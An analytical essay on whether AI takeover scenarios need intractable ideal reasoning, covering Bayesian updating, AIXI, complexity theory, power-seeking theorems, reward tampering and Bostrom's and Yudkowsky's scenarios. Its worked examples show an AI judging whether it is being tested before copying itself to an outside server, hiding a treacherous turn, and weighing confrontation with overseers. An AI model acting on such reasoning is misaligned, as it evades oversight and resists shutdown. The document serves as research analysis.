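# Do AI takeover scenarios assume reasoning that no real system could afford?

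## Ideal reasoning, its cost, and the argument against takeover scenarios

An AI takeover is an event, or a slow series of events, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against its will. Researchers who worry about one usually work from a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen. In a typical takeover threat model, a system works out that its developers are testing it, behaves well until the tests end, gathers money, computers and human helpers, and acts openly only once nobody can stop it. To do this, the system has to reason about its situation from limited evidence and choose actions whose benefits come much later. Some critics reply that reasoning this good takes more computation than any machine will ever have. Whether they are right depends on how good the reasoning has to be, and judging that requires a standard for good reasoning.

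### The ideal reasoner

The usual standard is the ideal reasoner, an imagined agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected utility, with computation free. Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence $E$ should move the probability of a hypothesis $H$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose an AI system assigns a 20% probability to being in a test and an 80% probability to doing a real job for real customers. It then finds a customer record with an obvious placeholder name, and such records appear in 60% of tests and 5% of real jobs. The probability of being in a test and seeing such a record is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the probability of being in a real job and seeing one is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The total probability of seeing one, $P(E)$, is 0.16, so the record raises the probability of a test from 20% to 0.12 / 0.16, or 75%.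 Revising probabilities on evidence in this way is called belief updating.

An agent can use expected utility to choose an action based on its beliefs. It gives each outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, multiplies the number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results for each action. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the system is deciding whether to copy itself to an outside server. Copying is worth 100 to the system in a real job and −50 in a test, where the developers would catch the system and retrain it. Doing nothing is worth 0. Before the system saw the record, the expected utility of copying was 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70. Afterwards it is 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 50 = −12.5, so the system does nothing.

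The sums are easy because there is only one unknown. With $n$ yes-or-no unknowns that may all depend on one another, a full table of beliefs has $2^n$ entries, which is about a billion for 30 unknowns and roughly $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The possibilities also multiply in planning. An agent with ten possible actions at each step, and ten things it might observe after each action, faces $10^{40}$ possible histories over twenty steps. These figures are for the most direct method, and methods that exploit structure in the problem often need far less computation.

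If computation really were free, one formula would cover everything. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an agent for a world about which it knows nothing except that some computer program generates it. At time $t$ AIXI takes the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[ r_t + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

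The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that outputs exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when a fixed reference computer $U$ runs it on the agent's actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. These percepts are the ones the agent has already had, followed by one possible future. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. This part updates beliefs, because programs that fail to reproduce the past drop out of the sum, and its weights favor simple explanations. The square bracket adds up the rewards $r$, which are part of the percepts, from now until step $m$, the end of the planning horizon (how far ahead a plan must look, in steps or time). The alternating maxima and sums apply expected utility at every step, with each maximum picking the best action and each sum averaging over what the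 world might do next.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, even with unlimited time, because some of the programs in the sum never finish and no general procedure can tell which ones. AIXI also measures simplicity by the length of a program and ignores its running time. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that an output can have a very short program and still take an enormous amount of work to produce.

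### Reasoning on a budget

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued in the 1950s that theorists should judge decision-makers by how well they use limited time, memory and information. He called reasoning judged this way bounded rationality. People and machines with such limits do what Simon called satisficing, which means they look for an option that is good enough and stop when they find one.

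Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies Simon's idea to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by choosing their own actions. Such an agent generally cannot compute the best policy over all possible futures, so it settles for a course of action that looks adequate given what it knows. It also has to decide how much computation, money and human attention to use in deciding, and how much risk to accept, so managing its own limits is part of its task. Foster adds a difficulty that the formulas above leave out. Classical planning programs search within a model of the world that engineers wrote for them, whereas a current agent must work out as it goes which observations matter, what a tool will do, and whether it can undo an action.

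"Good enough" is a loose standard, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted an exact one. The result was bounded optimality, which Russell and Devika Subramanian set out formally in 1995. Fix a machine $M$ and a class of environments $\mathbf{E}$, and consider the set $L_M$ of all programs that the machine can run. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

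where $V$ is the expected utility of the behaviour that results when $M$ runs program $l$, including whatever the agent loses by thinking too long. Optimality here belongs to the program and no longer to each action. A bounded-optimal chess program with two minutes on its clock may well play a second-best move. The requirement is only that no other program on the same machine would do better overall. So the intractability of ideal reasoning rules out the ideal reasoner without ruling out a bounded-optimal one, and it leaves open how capable the best program for a very large machine would be.

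Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes a related way to compare systems. He defines a system's "grasp" as the performance it can reach with different amounts of work, with the amount of outside information held fixed. Success that takes a lot of work is "grind". A chess novice may calculate at length to understand a position that an expert understands almost immediately. Chess programs show the same contrast. Most rely on search, which means generating and comparing candidate answers each time an answer is needed. But, as Sunehag notes, a neural network trained on the values that an engine's search assigns to moves can play strongly without searching when it picks a move. Such a network is a learned shortcut, a mapping from situation to answer that replaces most of the search with computation done earlier, during training. The technical name is amortized reasoning.

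Confusingly, "inference" has two meanings throughout this literature. Statisticians use it for belief updating, the kind of calculation in the placeholder example. AI engineers use it for running a trained model, as Foster does in describing a language model as an "inference engine" that maps prompts to responses. A statistician can update beliefs with a pencil, without running a model, and a language model can produce a reply without calculating any explicit probability about the world. "Belief updating" is the unambiguous name for the first activity. "Inference compute" is the computation used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it.

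### What "intractable" means

Critics of takeover scenarios take the word "intractable" from computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory that a problem demands grow with the problem's size. Four of its terms recur:

- P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ ("polynomial time").
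- NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that fast.
- An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.
- PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory bounded by a fixed power of $n$, however long it takes; it contains all of NP, and many questions about who can force a win in a game belong to it.

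Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the gap between finding a solution and checking one with a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. The standard example in the theory is 3-SAT, which Cook (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the variables makes a logical formula true, where the formula is made of clauses with at most three true-or-false variables each. Trying all $2^n$ settings of $n$ variables always works. An algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985 lowers the base from 2 to the golden ratio, about 1.618. For 100 variables, that reduces the number of steps from about $10^{30}$ to about $8 \times 10^{20}$, which is roughly a billion times fewer but still far too many to carry out. 3-SAT is both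 in NP and NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P = NP.

Nobody has settled whether P equals NP, though most computer scientists believe they differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they differ at 96% in late November, after Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Because the question is still open, an NP-hardness result is conditional. It implies that if P and NP differ, no algorithm solves every instance of the problem in polynomial time. Such results, conditional or not, establish worst-case hardness.

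Limits that depend on an unproven assumption can lose their support. Theorists derived many sharper limits from a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, according to which 3-SAT needs time exponential in $n$. In October 2026 AI systems at two companies refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$; an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. OpenAI published its own refutation at almost the same time. These results remove the premise of every limit that relied on the hypothesis, but they don't affect limits that assume only P ≠ NP. Theorems about growth rates are only loosely connected to what a machine can do in practice, and the refutation made no actual puzzle easier. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's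 algorithm does nothing but exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

Worst-case hardness covers every instance of a problem, including those that an adversary has built to be difficult. Users often need only good performance on the cases that turn up in practice, or an approximate solution. Quicksort, a common method for putting a list in order, can take on the order of $n^2$ steps on some lists, but programmers use it because it is usually faster than methods with better worst-case guarantees. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Even so, the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities and, by 2007, a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest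 possible. For some NP-hard problems, though, even getting close to the best answer is NP-hard.

The same distinction appears in arguments about P and NP. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) separates the formal conjecture from the looser idea that a computer can efficiently find any solution it can efficiently check. It also claims that AI and other advances in computing already deliver most of the benefits that P = NP would bring. This claim concerns the problems people want solved, and it is compatible with P ≠ NP.

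### The argument against the scenarios

The writer Ramez Naam gave an early version of the complexity argument. He was arguing against the "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself to godlike ability almost at once. He said that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Computational chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, and their problems are still hard. Naam thought that designing a better mind is probably the same kind of problem.

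*Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the reasoning of Naam and others as a chain. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse; agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes; so the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals; a slightly larger solution earns only a slightly larger reward; and slightly larger rewards have small consequences in the long run. The essay's author regards every one of these links as questionable or false. The chain concerns the impact of AI in general. Aimed at takeover in particular, the argument is shorter:

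1. Takeover scenarios require a system whose belief updating and planning are ideal or near-ideal.
2. Ideal and near-ideal reasoning are intractable for problems of the size and kind that the scenarios contain.
3. No real system can do what is intractable.
4. So no real system can do what the scenarios require, and the scenarios fail.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who takes the scenarios seriously has to reject one of them. A defender can deny premise 1 by arguing that the scenarios need much less than near-ideal reasoning. Aaronson argued this in a passage that the same essay quotes, saying that robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems quickly and would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution. Or a defender can accept that some scenarios demand very good reasoning and deny premise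 2, by arguing that learned shortcuts supply enough of it in the situations that actually arise, whatever happens in the worst case.

Critics have an answer to Aaronson's line, and it is the longer chain. If each improvement in reasoning costs more than the last and buys less, then a system that merely beats humans might not beat them by enough to matter. That objection needs different evidence from the claim that perfection is unaffordable, which is a reason to sort scenarios by the quality of reasoning they require. Three grades are enough:

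| Grade | What the scenario requires | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The system draws every conclusion that its evidence supports and always finds the best plan | The ideal reasoner |
| Near-ideal | The system may err, but its errors must stay small or rare even on the hardest problems in the plan | The ideal reasoner |
| Better than human | The system out-reasons the people and institutions that could stop it, by enough to win | Its opponents |

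Chess shows how far apart the lower two grades can be. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the chess engine Komodo had an expected score of about 0.94 per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, based on 2016 ratings. If that figure is read as a chance of winning, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Komodo was still some way from perfect play, since later engines were much stronger, but it was already good enough to beat the best human player.

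A long plan with no room for error requires very high reliability at each step. If a plan has 100 steps that must each succeed at the first attempt, and the system gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole plan works only about 37% of the time. For the plan to work 90% of the time, the system has to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. If the system can notice a failed step and try again, the reliability it needs at each attempt drops sharply.

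We can use this to grade a threat model by supposing, one step at a time, that the system errs about as often as a capable human would, or somewhat less. If the plan still works, better-than-human reasoning is enough. If the plan fails at the first error, the scenario needs at least near-ideal reasoning. If the plan depends on the system never missing anything that the evidence could reveal, the scenario needs ideal reasoning. Steps in the same scenario can have different grades, and the most demanding essential step sets the grade for the whole.

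## What the formal arguments for power-seeking assume

Most takeover threat models require the AI system to want power, or at least something that power would help it get. The first arguments for this assumption were informal, and researchers later turned parts of them into theorems. Because a proof has to state its assumptions, the theorems let us check how well an agent must reason before it has an incentive to seek power.

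### From basic drives to instrumental convergence

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain "basic drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, and it is convergent if it helps with a very wide range of final goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the standard examples. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips cannot make any after someone destroys it, so it has a reason to survive. It would also make fewer if someone changed its goal, so it has a reason to prevent that. Money, information and computing power help with nearly any goal. Tarsney groups all of these under power,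 the ability to influence what happens in the world.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims. The first is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for many goals and situations. Whether this is true doesn't depend on how well the agent reasons. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things, which requires them to see the connection and act on it. Most children know that money is useful without using Bayes' rule, so the informal argument doesn't require an ideal reasoner. But it is vague about how many goals make power useful and how much power is useful for them.

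### The theorem about optimal policies

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved an early theorem on instrumental convergence for an agent that divides resources among separate regions of its environment. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues later gave the first formal theory of what optimal policies tend to do, and most theorems since then build on it. They model the environment as a Markov decision process, which has finite sets of states and actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows each action. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy fixes what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns at least as much total reward as any other. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

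A small example shows how the theorem works. An agent can either let its operators switch it off, which is permanent, or walk into a corridor. The corridor leads to a red room and a blue room, and the agent stays for good in whichever one it enters. It cares about its average reward over a very long time, so only the final state matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to the three final states:

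| Off | Red room | Blue room | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Corridor |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Corridor |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Corridor |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Corridor |

Four of the six reward functions make entering the corridor the better choice. If a reward function makes "off" the best state, swapping the rewards of "off" and the red room makes the red room best, and swapping those of "off" and the blue room makes the blue room best. So for every reward function under which shutdown is best, there are two under which staying on is best, whichever three different numbers are used as rewards.

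Turner and colleagues generalize the exchange. Call all the rearrangements of a reward function $R$ its orbit. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of long-run destinations that the agent can reach, and suppose that $D$ contains a copy of $D'$, meaning that exchanging some state labels turns $D'$ into part of $D$. Suppose also that the agent's other worthwhile destinations share no states with these two sets. Then, for every $R$,

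$$\#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : D \text{ beats } D'\} \;\geq\; \#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : D' \text{ beats } D\}$$

where $D$ beats $D'$ if it contains an optimal destination and $D'$ does not. In the example $D$ is the two rooms and $D'$ is "off". The theorem matters for AI because shutdown is usually a single dead end, while staying on leads to many places. "Most reward functions" is the usual summary, but the inequality guarantees only that the reward functions on one side are at least as numerous as those on the other.

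The same paper defines the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of how well an optimal policy could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^{*}_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^{*}_R$ is the total discounted reward of the best policy starting from $s$. The subtraction removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction stops the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

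In this theory, optimality guarantees that behaviour follows reward, so if the exchange makes the red room best, the agent goes there, however long and complicated the route. Optimality also means that every existing option counts as available to the agent, including those it would never discover. The mathematics requires an optimal policy to exist, but nobody has to compute it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real environments are only partly observable. They expected their main conclusions to hold for learned policies too, but left the proof to later work.

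### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. It treats a way of making decisions as a function from a goal, such as a reward function, to the probability of each outcome. The function is retargetable from shutdown to staying on if rearranging the goal reliably turns a preference for shutdown into a preference for staying on. If $n$ rearrangements do this without ever producing the same goal twice, then every orbit contains at least $n$ goals that favor staying on for each one that favors shutdown. In the corridor example $n$ is 2, and with 999 rooms it would be 999.

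Optimal agents meet this condition, and so do much cruder ones. For example, a satisficer, Simon's agent that accepts anything good enough, might pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3. In the two rows of the table where "off" is worth 0, both rooms qualify, so the agent stays on. In the other four rows, "off" and one room qualify, so the agent is equally likely to shut down or stay on. No row makes shutdown the more likely choice.

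The result is similar for an agent that draws two of the three outcomes at random, possibly the same one twice, and takes the better. It ends up off with probability 5/9 when "off" is the best outcome, 3/9 when it is second best, and 1/9 when it is worst. So it is more likely to stay on than not in four of the six rows, the same four in which the optimal agent stays on. Even an agent that ignores its goal and picks one of the three outcomes at random stays on two-thirds of the time.

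Such an agent needs no judgment to choose an outcome, but it does need the skill to achieve it. Turner and Tadepalli assume that the agent picks a final outcome at random and then brings it about. They compare this to driving to a random destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.

How much skill this takes depends on the environment. Turner and Tadepalli use the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player starts in a room full of traps. Most of the screens a player could see after 1,000 steps lie outside that room, so an agent that perfectly maximizes reward for the final screen leaves the room under most reward functions. Finding the best screen by trying every sequence of the game's five actions would require $5^{1000}$ tries, or about $10^{699}$.

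Trained agents work differently because their limits affect whether the theorem applies. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the item-collecting rewards that Turner and Tadepalli consider. Rearranging those rewards cannot make it leave, so the theorem does not apply to it. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword there as well as the key in the first room, so swapping the rewards for the key and the sword is enough to make it leave. An agent therefore needs only enough ability to find and reach the extra options. A modest amount is enough in a video game, but the theorem does not estimate how much would be needed in a world where the extra options include escaping human control.

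Real goals also aren't random, because training shapes them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only goals compatible with training, meaning those for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. They illustrate this with the game CoinRun. During training the coin always lay at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

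Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. The rewards of states that the agent did not visit had no effect on its training, so swapping those rewards produces another compatible goal. Suppose the agent can reach and keep revisiting $n$ new states, and is far-sighted enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single reward at shutdown. Then $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, or 90% if $n$ is 9.

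This proof still assumes that the agent acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned. It also assumes that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, and that the agent cannot reach any state it knew in training from the new state. Together these assumptions are demanding, because the agent's planning ability must carry over perfectly to unfamiliar states even though training leaves its goal underdetermined. A system that relies on learned shortcuts might well lose both its goal and its planning ability in such states.

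### Agents that interfere with their reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards would probably try to seize control of the reward process. In their example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. From its experience, the agent can't tell whether reward depends on the number on the box or on what the camera sees. It could find out with a simple experiment, such as holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. If reward depends on what the camera sees, the agent gets the most reward by controlling the camera and making sure that nobody interferes.

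Hutter's AIXI is the ideal reward-maximizing agent, but the listed assumptions of this argument are weaker. They include that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a human, and that it plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing the downsides of an experiment against what the agent could learn from it. Another is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible at all. The experiment with the paper needs little planning, but defending the camera against people who want it back needs far more, and for that step the argument relies mostly on the assumption about beating opponents.

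*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same incentive for agents whose reward comes from a computer program, since they could gain by changing the program's code or output. It argues that humans can see how these exploits would raise reward, so a future learning system presumably could too. On this argument, noticing the exploits requires only human-level reasoning.

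### Do the theorems support the argument for catastrophe?

Thorstad objects that the theorems don't establish the very strong claim that the case for catastrophe needs, which is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Agents can want power or resources without going that far. Many people want money, for example, but few rob banks to get it, and almost nobody tries to take over the world. Avoiding shutdown falls well short of the strong claim, and so does seeking power in Turner and colleagues' sense, because even an agent that only wanted to save whales would want to be in a good position to save them. These objections don't depend on how much computation an agent would need.

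Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. With four dream states and two rooms, Dreamland contains the best outcome for two-thirds of the rearranged reward functions. If counting predicts behaviour, designers could make an AI safe by adding dream states. Thorstad thinks it more plausible that a sophisticated agent would regard the dream states as much the same. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and counting them can't show that agents will avoid shutdown either.

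Thorstad also objects that an agent may not easily have had the rearranged goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one he came close to having. He expects training to keep AI systems from such values in a similar way, and more reliably as they become more capable. This objection therefore doesn't support the argument that AI systems will reason too poorly to be dangerous.

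Krakovna and Kramar answer part of the complaint by leaving out goals that conflict with training, but they still pick at random from the remaining goals, so the complaint applies there too. The argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) does not depend on counting goals. A system with misaligned goals would behave well during training because it expects its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, and the high reward it earned would strengthen those goals. If this is right, training can favour the dangerous goals. But this is a prediction about training rather than a theorem, and it requires a system that can model its supervisors and notice when training has ended.

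Tarsney gives the best reply to the skeptics, responding to earlier work by Thorstad and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. He assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility in a finite decision tree. He describes each position in the tree by its available lotteries, which are the probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. If one position offers everything another offers and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the first position extends the other's possibilities in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving agent can usually do nothing and get the same lottery as if someone had destroyed it.

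This comparison involves no relabeling, so Dreamland is not a counterexample to it. Counting sheep does not give the agent what it could have had outside. When Tarsney allows relabeling, the result is weaker, and the position with more options is at least as likely to be chosen, but not necessarily more likely. In one of his cases, the additional option appeals only to agents who would have chosen that position anyway, so the split stays at 50–50.

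Tarsney's stronger results apply only when one option offers everything the other does and more, which is rare in real choices because taking one path usually closes off another. He also shows that no measure of this kind can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's goals, though he expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. So Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish the strong claim. Tarsney defends only one premise of the larger argument and says he is unsure how much weight that argument deserves. His agent is also an ideal reasoner that evaluates every lottery without using any time or computation. His argument that new information can never leave the agent with fewer options also ignores the time and computation that thinking takes.

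### When confrontation pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, moves from counting goals to a single decision. An agent earns a reward $r$ at every step. As long as it cooperates, humans may switch it off at each step with probability $p$. It can also confront them at a one-time cost $C$, after which nobody can switch it off. The two policies are worth

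$$V_{\text{coop}} = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)} \qquad V_{\text{conf}} = -C + \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}$$

With $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 1\%$, cooperation is worth 50.25 and confrontation is worth 99 minus the cost. The agent gains by confronting if the cost is below 48.75, or almost 49 steps' worth of reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 10\%$, the limit falls to about 3.7. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $p = 50\%$, the agent would not confront even if the cost were zero.

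Saklakov supports the motive with Turner and colleagues' theorem, but says it covers "almost all" reward functions. The theorem covers only "most" of them, and in the corridor example a third of the reward functions favor shutdown.

A bigger problem is that confrontation always succeeds in the model. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability $q$ and that failure means shutdown. The patient agent in the first case then gains from confrontation only if $99q - C$ exceeds 50.25, so even when $C = 0$ it needs a better than 50.8% chance of success. At 99% reliability per step, the 100-step plan discussed earlier has only a 37% chance, so the agent does better to cooperate. At 99.9%, the chance is about 90%, and the agent gains from confrontation as long as $C$ is below about 39. Poor planning can therefore remove the incentive for a takeover as well as the ability to carry one out.

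Saklakov discusses how hard planning is to compute, but applies this to the human overseers. Citing proofs that planning in partly observed environments is PSPACE-complete, Saklakov warns that overseers may be unable to check whether an agent has an incentive to confront them. The check is hard because the overseers would have to solve the agent's planning problem, and the agent faces the same problem. In the model, the agent avoids it by comparing two short formulas whose inputs it already knows. A real system would have to estimate $p$ and $C$, and find the plan whose cost $C$ represents.

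The difficulty also affects the paper's result about peace. Saklakov argues that if the agent would lose nothing by confronting humans, rational humans will strike first and no stable cooperation is possible. This assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but according to the paper, overseers may be unable to verify one of the agent's.

### Results that hold for limited reasoners

Some of the power results still hold when the agent makes small errors. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends them from optimal policies to policies within a small $\varepsilon$ of optimal. In the corridor example, the corridor's power exceeds that of "off" by 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, so an agent whose mistakes lower its average reward by less than 1/6 still has more power in the corridor. The extended results still assume near-ideal reasoning in the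 strict sense, because they measure the agent's errors by distance from the optimum.

Larger errors can reverse the ranking. Turner and colleagues describe an agent with $10^{10^{10}}$ possible actions. If it goes left, half of its next actions lead to one outcome and half to another. If it goes right, one action leads to a third outcome, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An optimal agent can choose among three outcomes on the right and two on the left, so with random rewards between 0 and 1 its power is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so its power on the right is only 1/2 and it should go left. Similarly, we wouldn't call someone buying a lottery ticket powerful just because choosing the winning ticket is one of their available policies.

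So a limited agent has reason to keep open the options it can find and use, and the theorem about retargetable agents assumes no more than that. An agent can understand that a machine cannot finish its work after shutdown with far less than near-ideal reasoning, so the first premise of the complexity argument is false for this step. The theorems don't show that such an agent would act against people, or that it would succeed if it did. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why policies that seek power tend to disempower others. If takeover scenarios need near-ideal reasoning, the agent would need it to plan the takeover.

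## What the written takeover scenarios assume

To plan a takeover, an AI system may need exceptional reasoning to learn something crucial from very little data, plan far ahead, hide its intentions, or coordinate with many copies of itself. The best-known scenarios differ a lot in how much of this reasoning they require, and some require more than their authors claim.

Real systems with goals can only approximate an ideal reasoner, and none of these scenarios describes its AI as one. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls such systems "pseudo-agents" and places them on a rough spectrum, with thermostats at the bottom and humans far enough up to be alarming. Many useful machines could stay low on the spectrum. A robot that kept a house tidy using a huge number of fixed responses, without ever looking for new ways to do it, would never think of a takeover. Every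 scenario with a deliberate takeover therefore needs a system that plans at least somewhat as people do, and the question is how much better than people it has to be.

### A single decisive strike

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set the pattern for many later scenarios. While an AI is weak, it cooperates because it foresees that its makers would otherwise switch it off or change its goals. Once it is strong enough to win, it attacks without warning, a shift Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Winning requires a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and resources large enough for complete world domination. In his main scenario, the AI gains this lead by improving itself and then preparing in secret. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) lists the abilities Bostrom gives such a system, including hacking, manipulating people, inventing weapons,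 and avoiding any takeover attempt that humans could detect and stop.

Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually every domain. His story needs more than this definition suggests, because a single closely watched system might not survive one revealing mistake. Suppose its preparations take 300 days and it has a 1% chance of giving itself away each day. It would then stay hidden to the end only about 5% of the time. To stay hidden 90% of the time, it would have to cut the daily risk to about 1 in 2,850. A faster system could be less careful, since one that finished in ten days would have about the same 90% chance at the original 1% daily risk.

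The most demanding of the famous scenarios is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which is on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. An AI with internet access orders custom proteins by email and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds self-replicating machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model", meaning that a real superintelligence would find a plan at least this good.

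The nanotechnology plan may not take long to carry out, but the AI has to design machines that nobody has ever built and get them right with few trials or none. Yudkowsky claims that systems much smarter than humans would learn from less evidence, and that the theoretical limits are very high. One such limit is that a single bit of information can eliminate at most half of the probability a learner has spread over its hypotheses. An ideal learner could thus find the right one of a billion equally likely hypotheses with 30 well-chosen yes-or-no observations. This limit doesn't account for the computation needed to work out what each hypothesis predicts. *AGI Ruin* doesn't say that any real system would come close to it, though Yudkowsky's older story "That Alien Message" comes much nearer to saying so. Still, the plan works only if the AI makes few errors on an extremely hard problem, so it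 assumes near-ideal reasoning.

Yudkowsky answers people who call such problems intractable by pointing to protein folding. He says critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve it without planet-sized computers, and that he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. This is a fair point against concluding that no machine will ever be useful on a problem because its general case is hard. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a large public collection of protein structures that scientists had measured over decades, and no such collection exists for working self-replicating machines.

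Much of the essay argues that humans will probably fail to align a superintelligence because they have to succeed on the "first critical try", but the AI's attack is a first try too. According to *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, theoretical knowledge comes mostly from trying things and recording what happened, so a system that attempts something radically new has no existing knowledge to help it. Yudkowsky's best answer is that the AI can wait until it is nearly certain of victory and another month of waiting is unlikely to change its plan. Humans can't choose their moment this way if several companies are racing to build the system. But waiting only helps an AI that can judge its own chances accurately, and the delay gives the overseers more time to notice something.

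Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology, because *AGI Ruin* lists several other levels of ability that he considers lethal. One is being able to reach the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on hacked computers. A system would have to be very good at hacking and AI research to do this, but it could practise both on a computer and quickly find out whether an attempt had worked.

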